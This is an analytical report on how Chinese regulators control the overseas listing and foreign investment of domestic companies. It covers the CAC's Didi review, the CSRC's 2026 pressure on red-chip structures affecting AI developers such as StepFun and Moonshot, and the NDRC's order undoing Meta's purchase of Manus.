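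Smaller companies are already more exposed to long reviews. Cerebras waited eight months for an answer, but it had hundreds of millions of dollars in customer prepayments, most of them from G42, to fund it in the meantime. A start-up with a year's cash cannot wait that long and may turn down a foreign investor to avoid the risk, an effect that researchers have tried to measure since FIRRMA.

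## Chinese data-security reviews before a foreign listing

A Chinese online platform with personal information on more than a million users must pass a cybersecurity review before it lists in a foreign country. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs these reviews and wrote the requirement in response to the New York listing of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. In the United States, CFIUS can likewise review a foreign investment in an American business that holds sensitive data on more than a million people.

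### Didi's year in New York

Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021 by selling shares at $14 each. The price valued the company at $67.5 billion, or $73 billion counting shares it had promised but not yet issued, according to a Reuters chronology. Officials had reportedly told it to wait. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a review and barred Didi from registering new users, and two days later it ordered Chinese app stores to remove the app. On 5 July it extended the investigation to two more companies with American listings, Fortune (2021) reported. Before New York trading resumed on 6 July, Didi's shares had fallen as low as $10.90. Bloomberg (2021) put the loss in market value at $22 billion.

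The review began after Didi had already raised $4.4 billion from the share sale, and the Cyberspace Administration of China had no authority over an American exchange. But the regulator controlled whether Didi could sign up passengers in China, where the company earned most of its revenue, and that was enough to give it leverage over the company.

Officials from the CAC, the police and the Ministry of State Security began an on-site investigation of Didi in July 2021. In December Didi announced that it would leave New York. It hoped to move to Hong Kong but put that plan on hold in March 2022. Didi told shareholders that its 26 apps could not return to Chinese app stores unless it delisted, according to the South China Morning Post. Shareholders approved the delisting on 23 May with about 96 percent of the votes cast, according to KrASIA's *Didi shareholders back US delisting, shares fall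 4%*. Didi's shares left the exchange in June and continued to trade over the counter.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), more than a quarter of what the IPO had raised, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine exceeded 4 percent of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). Didi could not resume registering new users until January 2023.

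### What the regulators feared

The CAC has never fully explained why it acted when it did. Its officials did not mention Didi's New York listing in their decision or in their answers to journalists (both translated in Webster (2022), *Translation*). They said that Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security and that the law required them to keep the details secret. Their concern is clearer in the rules they wrote afterwards, which require reviewers to consider whether a listing could let foreign governments influence, control or maliciously use important data or large amounts of personal information.

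Didi's records would interest a foreign intelligence service because they include passengers' home and work addresses and precise locations. In 2015 a Chinese state news site published Didi figures on rides to and from government ministries in Beijing. Someone with the full records could probably work out where many officials live.

A New York listing gives American officials and shareholders several ways to ask for such records. When Didi went public, Beijing was still refusing to let American inspectors read Chinese audit files, and Congress had threatened a trading ban over that refusal six months earlier. The SEC can also demand documents in an investigation, and it opened one into Didi's IPO. Shareholders who sue can ask a court for internal records. Didi's vice-president Li Min responded to the suspicions by saying that the company kept all its domestic user data on servers in China.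 This was only a partial answer, because American courts can order a company to produce records it keeps abroad.

Little data would probably get out by these routes. An auditor checking Didi's revenue needs a sample of trips and the matching payments, not a map of everyone's movements.

### How a review works

The CAC and twelve other agencies issued the revised Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took effect on 15 February 2022. The 2020 version dealt with equipment and services bought by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The CAC had used that version against Didi, although Creemers and Webster (2022) point out in *Translation* that its connection to a share sale was unclear. The revised version explicitly covers foreign listings.

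A company must apply before it files for a listing with a foreign securities regulator, according to CAC guidance summarised in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China expands scope of revised Cybersecurity Review Measures*. It submits a declaration, its own analysis of the effects on national security, and its draft IPO documents. The process then has up to four stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
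| Deciding whether a review is needed | Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC | 10 working days |
| Preliminary review | Cybersecurity Review Office | 30 working days, plus 15 in complex cases |
| Comments on the draft conclusion | Other agencies, including the police and the securities regulator | 15 working days |
| Special review, if the agencies disagree | Cybersecurity Review Office, with approval from the Communist Party's cyberspace commission | Usually 90 working days, with extensions possible |

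A simple case can therefore take up to 55 working days, or eleven weeks. A case that goes through every stage can take 160 working days, or more than seven months, and longer if the office extends the special review. Time spent waiting for additional documents the office requests does not count toward these limits.

When the CAC announced the rules, Al Jazeera reported that a company would be barred from listing abroad if the reviewers found that national security could suffer. The Measures contain no appeal procedure, but a company that thinks the reviewers are unfair can report them to the Cybersecurity Review Office, which employs them, or to another "relevant department".

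The reviewers have wide discretion. They consider the risk that someone could steal, leak or illegally export data, the risk of foreign government control, and any other factor that could harm data security. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that the Measures do not specify how the CAC will assess the data risks. They also do not define "online platform operator".

A company below the million-user threshold can also be reviewed at any time, including after it has listed. Any agency in the system can propose a review of data handling that it believes may affect national security, and the Party commission can approve it. During the review, the company must take whatever steps the reviewers require to reduce the risk.

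### The different treatment of Hong Kong

The duty to apply covers listings in a foreign country (*guowai*). Chinese regulators generally use another word, *jingwai*, when they mean to include Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory outside the mainland. Creemers and Webster thought the wording might exempt Hong Kong but had seen no official confirmation. China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China’s New Cybersecurity Review Measures* reports that industry experts read the wording the same way and that the Measures could push IPOs towards Hong Kong.

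Companies with many millions of users have followed that reading and listed in Hong Kong without applying for a review. In a November 2021 draft regulation, the CAC proposed requiring a review for any Hong Kong listing that might affect national security. The State Council dropped that clause from the final text, the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect in January 2025. The agencies can still open a review themselves, so a company listing in Hong Kong may be reviewed even though it does not have to apply.

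### Data for foreign authorities

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts what a company can do after it has listed. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The rule applies however many users a company has, and whether or not the data is personal or secret. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence if the consequences are serious. Article 177 of the securities law already restricted documents about securities business, and Article 36 covers all the other data a company stores in China.

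Suppose the SEC suspects that a Chinese chatbot company listed on Nasdaq has made up half its subscribers, and orders it to hand over account records from its servers in Shanghai. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, the company first needs Beijing's approval. If Beijing refuses, the company has to break the law of one country or the other, and an American investor cannot know in advance which law it will break.

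Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain in 虎嗅网's *从资本出境到能力出境* (2026) that commercial arbitration bodies do not count as foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities, so sending them evidence does not usually need this approval. But the lawyers also warn that even routine filings with a foreign regulator can count as a data export, which has its own rules.

### What a review of an AI developer would look at

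A Chinese company with a popular chatbot would almost certainly have to apply for a review before listing on Nasdaq. MiniMax told investors that its products had served more than 200 million people by September 2025, 200 times the threshold. Many of them live outside China, but the text of the Measures does not limit the count to Chinese users. A developer that sells its model only to a few hundred businesses might fall below the threshold, unless it holds the personal data of those businesses' customers.

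Chat logs would probably worry reviewers most, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and employees paste in contracts, source code and drafts of official documents. A reviewer would want to know where the company stores the logs, how long it keeps them and which staff can search them. Engineers in a foreign office with standing access to a server in Beijing could be a problem even if no file leaves the country. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers call such long-term remote access the risk companies most easily underestimate after an overseas investment.

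Training data is harder to judge. Chinese law gives special protection to "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Text from public websites will rarely qualify, but hospital records, detailed maps or factory data that a customer supplies for fine-tuning might. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) raises the same possibility for the data behind Manus's agents. The law defines data as any record of information, so a model's weights might count too, though no public case seems to have decided this.

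A developer could try to satisfy the reviewers by keeping logs on the mainland and cutting off foreign staff's access to them. It could also hand the data to a third party Beijing trusts. According to a South China Morning Post timeline, Reuters reported in 2021 that Didi had discussed letting Westone, a state-owned information-security firm, manage its data, which Didi denied.

The CAC does not seem to have announced a review of any language-model developer's listing. MiniMax and Zhipu, the obvious candidates, listed in Hong Kong. So nobody outside the government knows how reviewers would treat chat logs or model weights.

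### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent changes are in the laws around the Measures. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing power, along with closer safety supervision (金, 2026, *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*). It also raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan and added penalties for large data leaks (方, *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*).

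A separate regulation on risk assessments, in force since 20 August 2026, matters more for listings. Companies that handle important data must now assess their risks every year and report to their regulator, and the CAC shares the results with the police and state security, according to *三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (刘, 2026). Officials can order a company to fix a problem, and to stop processing important data if it fails to do so. The CAC will therefore have records on a developer that holds such data long before the developer plans an IPO.

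On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security said that more than 60 percent of the AI companies it had inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal 2026) adds that the ministry gave neither the number of companies inspected nor their names. If those companies are roughly typical, a reviewer looking for a reason to delay an AI developer's listing could find one more often than not.

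### The regulators' own case

The CAC had real grounds for complaint against Didi. It found that Didi had illegally handled 64.7 billion pieces of personal information over seven years, including 107 million face-recognition records and almost 12 million screenshots from passengers' photo albums. Didi had also stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. A European privacy regulator would probably have fined the company for several of these violations. Congress has made the national-security argument too, ordering ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business largely because Beijing might demand its users' data.

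The timing still suggests that privacy was not the main concern. The CAC announced its review two days after the IPO, though by its own account the violations began in 2015. Delisting also did nothing to protect passengers, since an app can copy their photos wherever its owner's shares trade. The CAC accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and evading supervision, which sounds more like anger at disobedience than concern for privacy. *China proposes tighter rules on offshore listings* (2022), in the state-run Global Times, presents the 2022 rules partly as retaliation, calling them a "proportionate response" to foreign crackdowns on Chinese firms.

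### How much the threat deters

Some companies shelved or delayed overseas listings without any formal order. LinkDoc, a Beijing company that analyses medical data, shelved an American IPO of up to $211 million within a week of the first measures against Didi. ByteDance, now one of China's largest AI developers, had reportedly put off an overseas listing earlier in 2021 after officials told it to deal with data-security risks. Such companies have to weigh the money they could raise against the chance of losing their app and a review that might last most of a year, under a test they cannot predict.

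The review alone has not stopped Chinese companies from listing in the United States. 王, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结*, count 36 that listed there in 2024, two years after the Measures took effect, 25 in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. They attribute the decline to stricter listing clearance by China's securities regulator, Nasdaq's closer supervision of Chinese companies and its proposals for stricter requirements on new Chinese listings. They do not mention the cybersecurity review. They expect a Chinese regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, to limit American listings. Many of the companies that listed in 2024 were small and probably had far fewer than a million users.

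The threat is greatest for a developer whose users are mostly in China, because the CAC can cut it off from those users even after the IPO. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad and could survive losing its Chinese apps, although its engineers in Shanghai would still be under Chinese jurisdiction.

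## Chinese approval of listings outside the mainland

An AI developer that lists in Hong Kong can usually avoid a cybersecurity review, but it must still file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Since 2023 this requirement has applied to every Chinese company that wants to sell shares outside the mainland, wherever its parent company is registered. In 2026 the CSRC used the requirement to push companies with parents in the Cayman Islands and similar places to move the parent's registration to the mainland.

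### The gap before 2023

For about two decades, whether a Chinese company needed the CSRC's permission to list outside the mainland depended on where its parent was registered. A mainland-registered company selling H shares, which trade in Hong Kong, had to apply to the CSRC before it applied to the exchange, wait for an acknowledgement that lawyers called the "Initial Pass", and then obtain the approval itself, according to The Legal 500's *Hong Kong legal update on the Trial Administrative Measures*. A red-chip company, whose parent was registered offshore, needed neither the acknowledgement nor the approval, even if it ran the same business. Founders could therefore avoid this process by setting up a Cayman company, which many wanted anyway so they could raise money from dollar funds.

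Beijing had decided to close this gap before Didi's IPO in June 2021. That March, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council called for a revision of the listing rules, which dated from the 1990s. The CSRC later explained that some companies listed abroad had falsified their accounts, and that others had gone abroad deliberately to escape regulation. The rules had not yet been revised when officials reportedly told Didi to wait, so the CSRC had no filing it could hold back.

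### What a company has to file

The new rules, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023), took effect on 31 March 2023. They cover mainland companies that list abroad directly and foreign-registered parents that list on the strength of a Chinese business. A foreign-registered company must file if it meets two conditions:

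- Its Chinese companies account for more than half of its revenue, profit, total assets or net assets. Any one of the four is enough.
- It does the main part of its business in China, has its main premises there, or has senior managers who are mostly Chinese citizens or residents.

A developer that earns 70 percent of its revenue abroad has to file with the CSRC if most of its assets and engineers are in Shanghai. The CSRC also applies a "substance over form" principle, so a company that falls just short of the numerical thresholds may have to file too.

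The company must file within three working days of applying to the foreign regulator or exchange. A red-chip company names its main Chinese operating business to file for it. The filing consists of a report, an opinion from the company's lawyers and a description of its shareholders. The banks and law firms must check all of it, and their documents may not disparage China's laws, policies or business environment.

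The CSRC has less control over a company once it has listed. A company that sells more shares in the same market files with the CSRC within three working days after the sale, so MiniMax can raise more money in Hong Kong before notifying the CSRC. To list in New York as well, it would have to go through the whole process again.

The rules give five grounds for stopping a listing: a law or state rule expressly forbids it; the responsible ministries find that it may endanger national security; the company or its controlling owner has committed certain economic crimes in the past three years; the company is under formal investigation for a crime or serious violation; or there is a major dispute over who owns the controlling shares. If one of these grounds might apply, the CSRC can consult other ministries. A company that needs a security review must complete it before it applies abroad, and ministries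 can require it to sell parts of its business first.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission has 20 working days to finish its review once the documents are complete, not counting time the company spends answering questions or ministries spend giving their views. In practice, companies with a variable interest entity (VIE) took 475 days to clear, compared with 252 or 190 days for companies with other structures, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026).

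The CSRC presented the system as a lighter one that replaced licensing with filing, and companies at first treated it as a formality. The Bamboo Works' *Chinese securities regulator puts lid on Hong Kong IPO tea party* describes how that changed in 2024, when the CSRC seemed to start using the filings to control how many companies listed. None of the five published grounds for refusal mentions Cayman companies, so the CSRC has no obvious basis for refusing a company simply because its parent is a Cayman company, but it can get much the same result by asking more questions.

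A company that lists without filing faces a fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, and its managers, bankers and lawyers can be fined too. The CSRC announced its first such case in April 2026, against a food company that had listed on Nasdaq through a merger. The proposed fines totaled 5.2 million yuan, about $760,000 (Zhou 2026, *CSRC reaffirms US listing access, issues first penalty for offshore filing*). That is small compared with what an AI developer would raise, but Nasdaq suspended the shares within hours, which should worry investors more than the fine.

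### The tightening of 2026

*Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* (ION Analytics) cites a banker who said the CSRC had begun asking red-chip applicants to restructure in 2025. This became public on 17 March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) described restrictions that stopped short of a ban. The CSRC denied imposing a ban. According to the Macau Daily Times, it said it had told a "small number" of companies to dismantle their structures because some red-chip companies had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks". It also told Reuters that it was examining the "necessity and compliance" of red-chip structures, especially those formed after March 2023.

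Companies now had to show why they needed a foreign parent. On 17 April the CSRC asked Frontera Therapeutics and an applicant called Big Pizza for the terms, prices and tax payments behind their structures. It accepted seven red-chip applications in the month after the March reports, none of them from a company with a VIE. By then, the only VIE company it had cleared in 2026 was Manycore Tech, a maker of spatial design software, in February.

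In June the CSRC approved a Hong Kong listing by Momenta, a self-driving developer with a Cayman parent. *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026) reports that this was the first approval of a red-chip company in more than four months. The CSRC had therefore not stopped approving such listings entirely.

A broader slowdown began in September. The CSRC held back listings by AI, chip and humanoid-robot companies after a frenzy in their shares, then examined other applications more closely as markets weakened. At least six robot makers were preparing IPOs, and their listings were effectively on hold despite the lack of a formal ban, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Regulators Slow Humanoid Robot IPOs Amid Valuation Concerns* (2026). In early November the Financial Times reported that the CSRC had told investment banks to pause IPOs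 until markets recovered. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports*, 2026).

Later that month, the CSRC told some law firms that it would not approve overseas listings by red-chip companies formed after the 2023 rules unless they first moved their registration to China. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the 2023 rules, because the CSRC has published no such requirement and the Reuters report, which AsiaOne carried on 21 November, relied on people who would not be named because the guidance was confidential. The CSRC did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One of the sources said the CSRC took the harder line because most red-chip applicants had failed to convince it that they needed their structure.

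If the report is accurate, the requirement would not apply to MiniMax, which began raising money in 2021, but a developer founded today would have to plan for it from the start. Older red-chip companies would still have to pass the March necessity test.

By Reuters' count, the CSRC had approved Hong Kong listings for 6 red-chip companies in 2026 by late November, against 50 in 2025. The comparison probably overstates the fall. The law firm Han Kun, whose figures ION Analytics published, counted these approvals from CSRC data:

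| Where the company planned to list | Where its parent was registered | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Mainland China | 38 | 102 |
| Hong Kong | Abroad | 31 | 29 |
| United States | Abroad | 55 | 12 |
| Singapore | Abroad | 1 | 2 |
| Taiwan | Abroad | 0 | 7 |

The four rows for parents registered abroad add up to exactly 50 in 2025, so Reuters' figure for that year seems to include every market. For Hong Kong alone, the number would have fallen from 29 to 6, still a drop of almost 80 percent with five weeks of the year left. The number of mainland-registered companies cleared for Hong Kong had almost tripled between 2024 and 2025, so companies were already moving to the structure that Beijing prefers.

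### What moving home involves

A red-chip company that wants to switch to an H-share structure has to exchange its investors' shares in the Cayman parent for shares in the Chinese company or cash. It also has to cancel any VIE contracts, replace the staff's options over Cayman shares, and convert the Chinese business into a joint-stock company, the legal form that can issue H shares.

The Chinese company may not have enough money to buy out the foreign holders. Caixin describes bridge loans and circular deals, in which investors are paid for their old shares and put the money back into the Chinese company. These payments cross China's border, so exchange controls apply, and officials who examine them may find mistakes the founders made when they set up the offshore company years earlier.

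The taxes include 10 percent on money the Chinese business pays out to its foreign parent, possibly another 10 percent on the investors' gains, and 20 percent on the founders' income. Suppose a dollar fund paid $20 million for shares now worth $100 million. If the tax office treats the exchange as a sale of a Chinese business, the fund owes 10 percent of its $80 million gain, or $8 million, though it may not have received any cash.

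All of this can delay an IPO by 6 to 12 months. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies in April not to rush into it just because the market was nervous. After the November guidance, companies formed since 2023 may not have a choice.

StepFun had unusually good reasons for moving its parent company to the mainland early. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded StepFun in 2023 to build models for phones, cars and other devices. Its shareholders include Shanghai state funds and an arm of the state insurer China Life. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) explains that state investors need approval to hold shares in an offshore parent, and that regulators ask why a company with so much domestic money needs one.

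StepFun converted its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April and dismantled its VIE structure the same month so that it could list H shares directly, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on the Wall Street Journal. It was then preparing to apply for a Hong Kong listing as early as 8 June, at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

The move did not interrupt its funding. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and almost $2.5 billion in May, from investors that included the phone maker ZTE and the Hong Kong government's investment company. Together the two rounds brought in over 20 billion yuan, roughly six times what MiniMax had expected from its IPO. StepFun's revenue in 2025 was only about 500 million yuan, so it relies heavily on investors, but so far it has not needed to raise money on the stock market.

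StepFun also did not list quickly after moving its domicile home. In late November, more than seven months after the conversion, Reuters still described the listing as planned and said the company had been working on its change of domicile. Some steps may have remained, or the autumn slowdown may have delayed the listing.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi chatbot, faces a harder restructuring because it must renegotiate, under Chinese law, each investor's rights to sell or redeem its shares. By April it had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, while its founder Yang Zhilin held 79 percent of the Chinese company. By June it was dismantling its offshore structure anyway. It had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and no urgent need for an IPO, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site.

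Smaller developers are adapting too. Chang (2026) reported in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* that 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Lee Kai-fu, has restructured its offshore holding company and hopes to list in Hong Kong in 2027. The company no longer tries to build frontier models, so the delay matters less to the question of who controls such models.

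### Why Beijing tightened

Observers have offered four explanations: control of technology, weak markets, protection of investors, and fear of capital flight. They explain different developments, so the pressure on red-chip companies, which began by March, is best considered separately from the general slowdown that began in September.

The explanation most relevant to AI is control of technology. Lawyers and bankers told ION Analytics that Beijing wants to keep AI data, models and computing out of offshore companies, and perhaps to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries. They also pointed to the Manus deal. The commerce ministry announced its review in January, days after the parties said the deal had closed, and one lawyer concluded that China finds it very difficult to regulate a company in real time when it is headquartered abroad.

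But the red-chip applicants in the CSRC's queue in March included a chain of butcher and grocery shops, a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand, which a policy aimed at AI would not need to cover. Momenta, whose cars record Chinese streets, would be a strange exception to such a policy. Beijing also still wants AI developers to sell shares. In June the CSRC's chairman announced that Shanghai's STAR Market would let developers of large models list through a route with no profit test, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). The 2023 rules even require overseas offerings to go mainly to foreign investors. Beijing seems to object more to a foreign parent company than to foreign shareholders.

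A fear of capital flight explains that distinction better. Three people told Reuters in March that the tightening began with the NDRC, which worried that nobody was properly supervising how red-chip companies used the money they raised (Khaleej Times, *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, 2026). A Cayman company can leave its IPO money outside China, while a mainland company is subject to Chinese exchange controls, as are its foreign shareholders when they sell. This concern applies to a hotpot chain as much as to an AI laboratory. China's new outbound investment regulation also affects offshore holding companies (China Briefing, *China ODI Regulations 2026*, 2026). The main weakness of this explanation is that it rests on anonymous sources, and the NDRC did not comment.

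Weak markets explain much of what happened in the autumn, but not the pressure in March, when Hong Kong was booming. The CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, fell 8.5 percent in October, its worst month in more than a decade, and regulators often hold back new shares in a falling market because they compete with existing ones for buyers. Listings at home slowed too. The mainland exchanges accepted only 6 IPO applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). Part of that drop is probably seasonal, since many companies apply in June before their year-end accounts go out of date.

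The September slowdown began before the October crash, though, and investor protection better explains it for robot makers. Shares in Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, rose more than fivefold on their Shanghai debut and then fell 55 percent. The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026) reports that regulators doubted whether sales to state-backed projects reflected real demand. Local governments had paid for robot data centres and put up most of the money for joint ventures, and this spending then appeared as revenue in the companies' accounts. Securities regulators in any country would worry about that. Investor protection is a less convincing reason for refusing red-chip companies, because moving a parent company from the Cayman Islands to Shanghai does not make the business safer, though it may make its owners easier to identify.

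Beijing most likely wants red-chip companies under its own law mainly to control their money, with the Manus case as an extra reason in AI. The autumn slowdown was probably mostly a response to markets that overheated and then fell. If, once markets recover, the CSRC quickly clears mainland-registered AI developers but keeps refusing red-chip ones, this reading is probably right. If it still holds back AI developers that have already moved their registration to the mainland, technology control probably matters more than this reading assumes.

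### What Hong Kong loses

Hong Kong will probably see listings delayed more than lost. A red-chip company that reincorporates on the mainland can still sell H shares in the city. Of the 186 companies that had applied in 2026 by 18 March, 154 planned to sell H shares and about 27 were red-chip companies, according to GMT8 Press. At the end of October nearly 600 applications were pending, most of them from mainland companies, although the number from red-chip companies is not public because some applied confidentially. The CSRC cleared 131 Hong Kong listings in 2025, and at that rate it would need more than four years to get through the pending applications. Some applicants already have clearance and others will give up, but the CSRC, rather than the exchange, now largely decides how quickly the rest can list.

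The exchange has little room to object. When asked about the November guidance, it said it welcomed companies with various ownership structures, provided they met the rules in Hong Kong "and other relevant jurisdictions".

Hong Kong's larger loss may be its appeal to dollar funds, which usually invest in offshore companies and count on a Hong Kong IPO to get their money out. In a mainland-registered company, they must hold their shares for 12 months after the listing and then deal with Chinese exchange controls. Founders lose out too, because offshore parent companies made it easier to give them extra votes and to pay staff in shares. In March the exchange proposed lowering the market value a company needs to list with such extra votes from HK$40 billion to HK$20 billion, according to Law.asia. The proposal was meant to attract technology founders, but that same month Beijing began to question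 the offshore companies through which many of them had planned to list.

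## Chinese control over who may fund or buy its AI companies

Even a Chinese developer that never lists its shares may need Beijing's consent to accept some investors. China reviews foreign investment for threats to national security, much as CFIUS does in the United States. In April 2026 it used that power to make the American company Meta give up an AI company it had already bought. Beijing has since tightened its rules on Chinese investment abroad and, according to press reports, has told leading developers to refuse American investment.

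### The 2021 review measures

The National Development and Reform Commission's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) took effect on 18 January 2021. China had reviewed foreign takeovers of its companies since 2011, and the Measures extended this to new projects and to investment "through other means". They cover direct and indirect foreign investment in mainland China and apply in much the same way to investors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. An office inside the NDRC, led jointly by the NDRC and the commerce ministry, runs the reviews.

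An investor must declare a deal of any size in the arms industry or in a business near a military site. In other important fields, including information technology, internet services and "key technologies", the investor must declare a deal only if it gains actual control.

The definition of control is broad. An investor has control if it owns at least half the shares, if a smaller stake gives it enough votes to exercise major influence over board or shareholder resolutions, or if any other arrangement gives it major influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A venture fund with 15 percent of a model developer and a veto over its budget might well qualify. Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* (2020), a newsletter's article-by-article commentary, noted that the Measures contain no minimum deal size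 and no definition of key technologies.

The office has 15 working days to decide whether a declared deal needs a review, 30 for an ordinary review, and 60 more for a special review if the ordinary one leaves a concern. The parties may not complete the deal in the meantime. The three stages can take up to 105 working days, or about five months. The wait can be longer because the clock stops while the parties supply missing documents and restarts if they change the deal. Officials can also extend the special review, and the Measures set no limit on the extension.

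After a review, the office can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. An investor who has already completed a prohibited deal must sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before it. The Measures set no date after which a completed deal is safe from review. They contain no fines, but a party that refuses to declare a deal or breaks its conditions gets a bad mark on its state credit record, which can bring penalties from other agencies. Nobody can appeal against a decision or challenge it in court. Anyone, including a competitor, can propose a review.

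When the Measures came out, officials promised precise reviews and said they would not define security too broadly. Manus was the first public test of that promise in AI.

### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong started his first software company in Wuhan in about 2015. In April 2022 he and his colleagues set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers reportedly built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed in about 2023. This history comes from Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer.

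Manus became famous within days of its launch in March 2025, and Chinese state media and the Wuhan government praised it as the next DeepSeek. Benchmark then invested, and by the summer Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026), the company closed its offices in Wuhan and Beijing, dismissed most of its other Chinese staff, deleted its Chinese social media account and blocked users in China.

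The Internet Governance Project, a research group, thinks the American outbound investment rule caused this. A company that wants American investors may have to move its headquarters, spending and customers out of China to escape the rule. Investors also write such changes into their contracts. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes clauses that require key staff to leave China, require the company to stop serving Chinese customers, or make it buy back the investor's shares if a regulator acts against it.

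Manus gave other reasons for breaking with China, saying it had always meant to be an international company and needed access to American models such as Claude. That is plausible for a company that built its product on other developers' models. But it broke with China so soon after receiving the American money that the rule was probably at least part of the cause.

By December 2025 Manus had annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $3 billion, most often about $2 billion. Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would end its services and operations in China.

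### The order to undo the sale

Ten days later, on 8 January 2026, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry would work with other departments to check whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether the move to Singapore had itself required an export licence.

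In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The Chambers analysis says this was guidance and not a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Even such informal advice is powerful, because the founders had moved their company to Singapore and could no longer be sure of getting back to it.

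On 27 April the NDRC published a one-sentence decision that prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). It did not name Meta or give a reason. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). President Trump was due in Beijing less than a month later.

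This was China's first use of the Measures to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The firm explains why officials chose them over the laws the commerce ministry had listed in January. Export-control and data rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but officials would have had to produce evidence of harm to competition and publish an explanation. The export catalogue also had no entry for language models or AI agents, though the technology controls Beijing proposed in October may narrow that gap.

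State television gave the nearest thing to an official explanation, saying the ban targeted companies that go abroad "bathing-style", meaning that they first wash off their Chinese origins (phrase quoted in 杨, 2026, *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*).

### Manus after Meta

Meta complied, and by June it had separated Manus's operations from its own and stopped sharing data with it. By then, Manus's original investors were planning to buy the company back for about $2 billion. Sophia reported for Reuters that Benchmark would not take part. By July, Tencent, which already owned shares, was negotiating to become the largest shareholder (Dina 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*).

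On 11 August Manus told its customers that it would soon be independent again and that it had to delete the data some of them had generated since 29 December, the day Meta bought the company. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) gave them until 23 August to make a backup, which they could restore two days later. The deletion was in line with the order to return everything to its earlier state, but the backups meant that little data had to be lost permanently.

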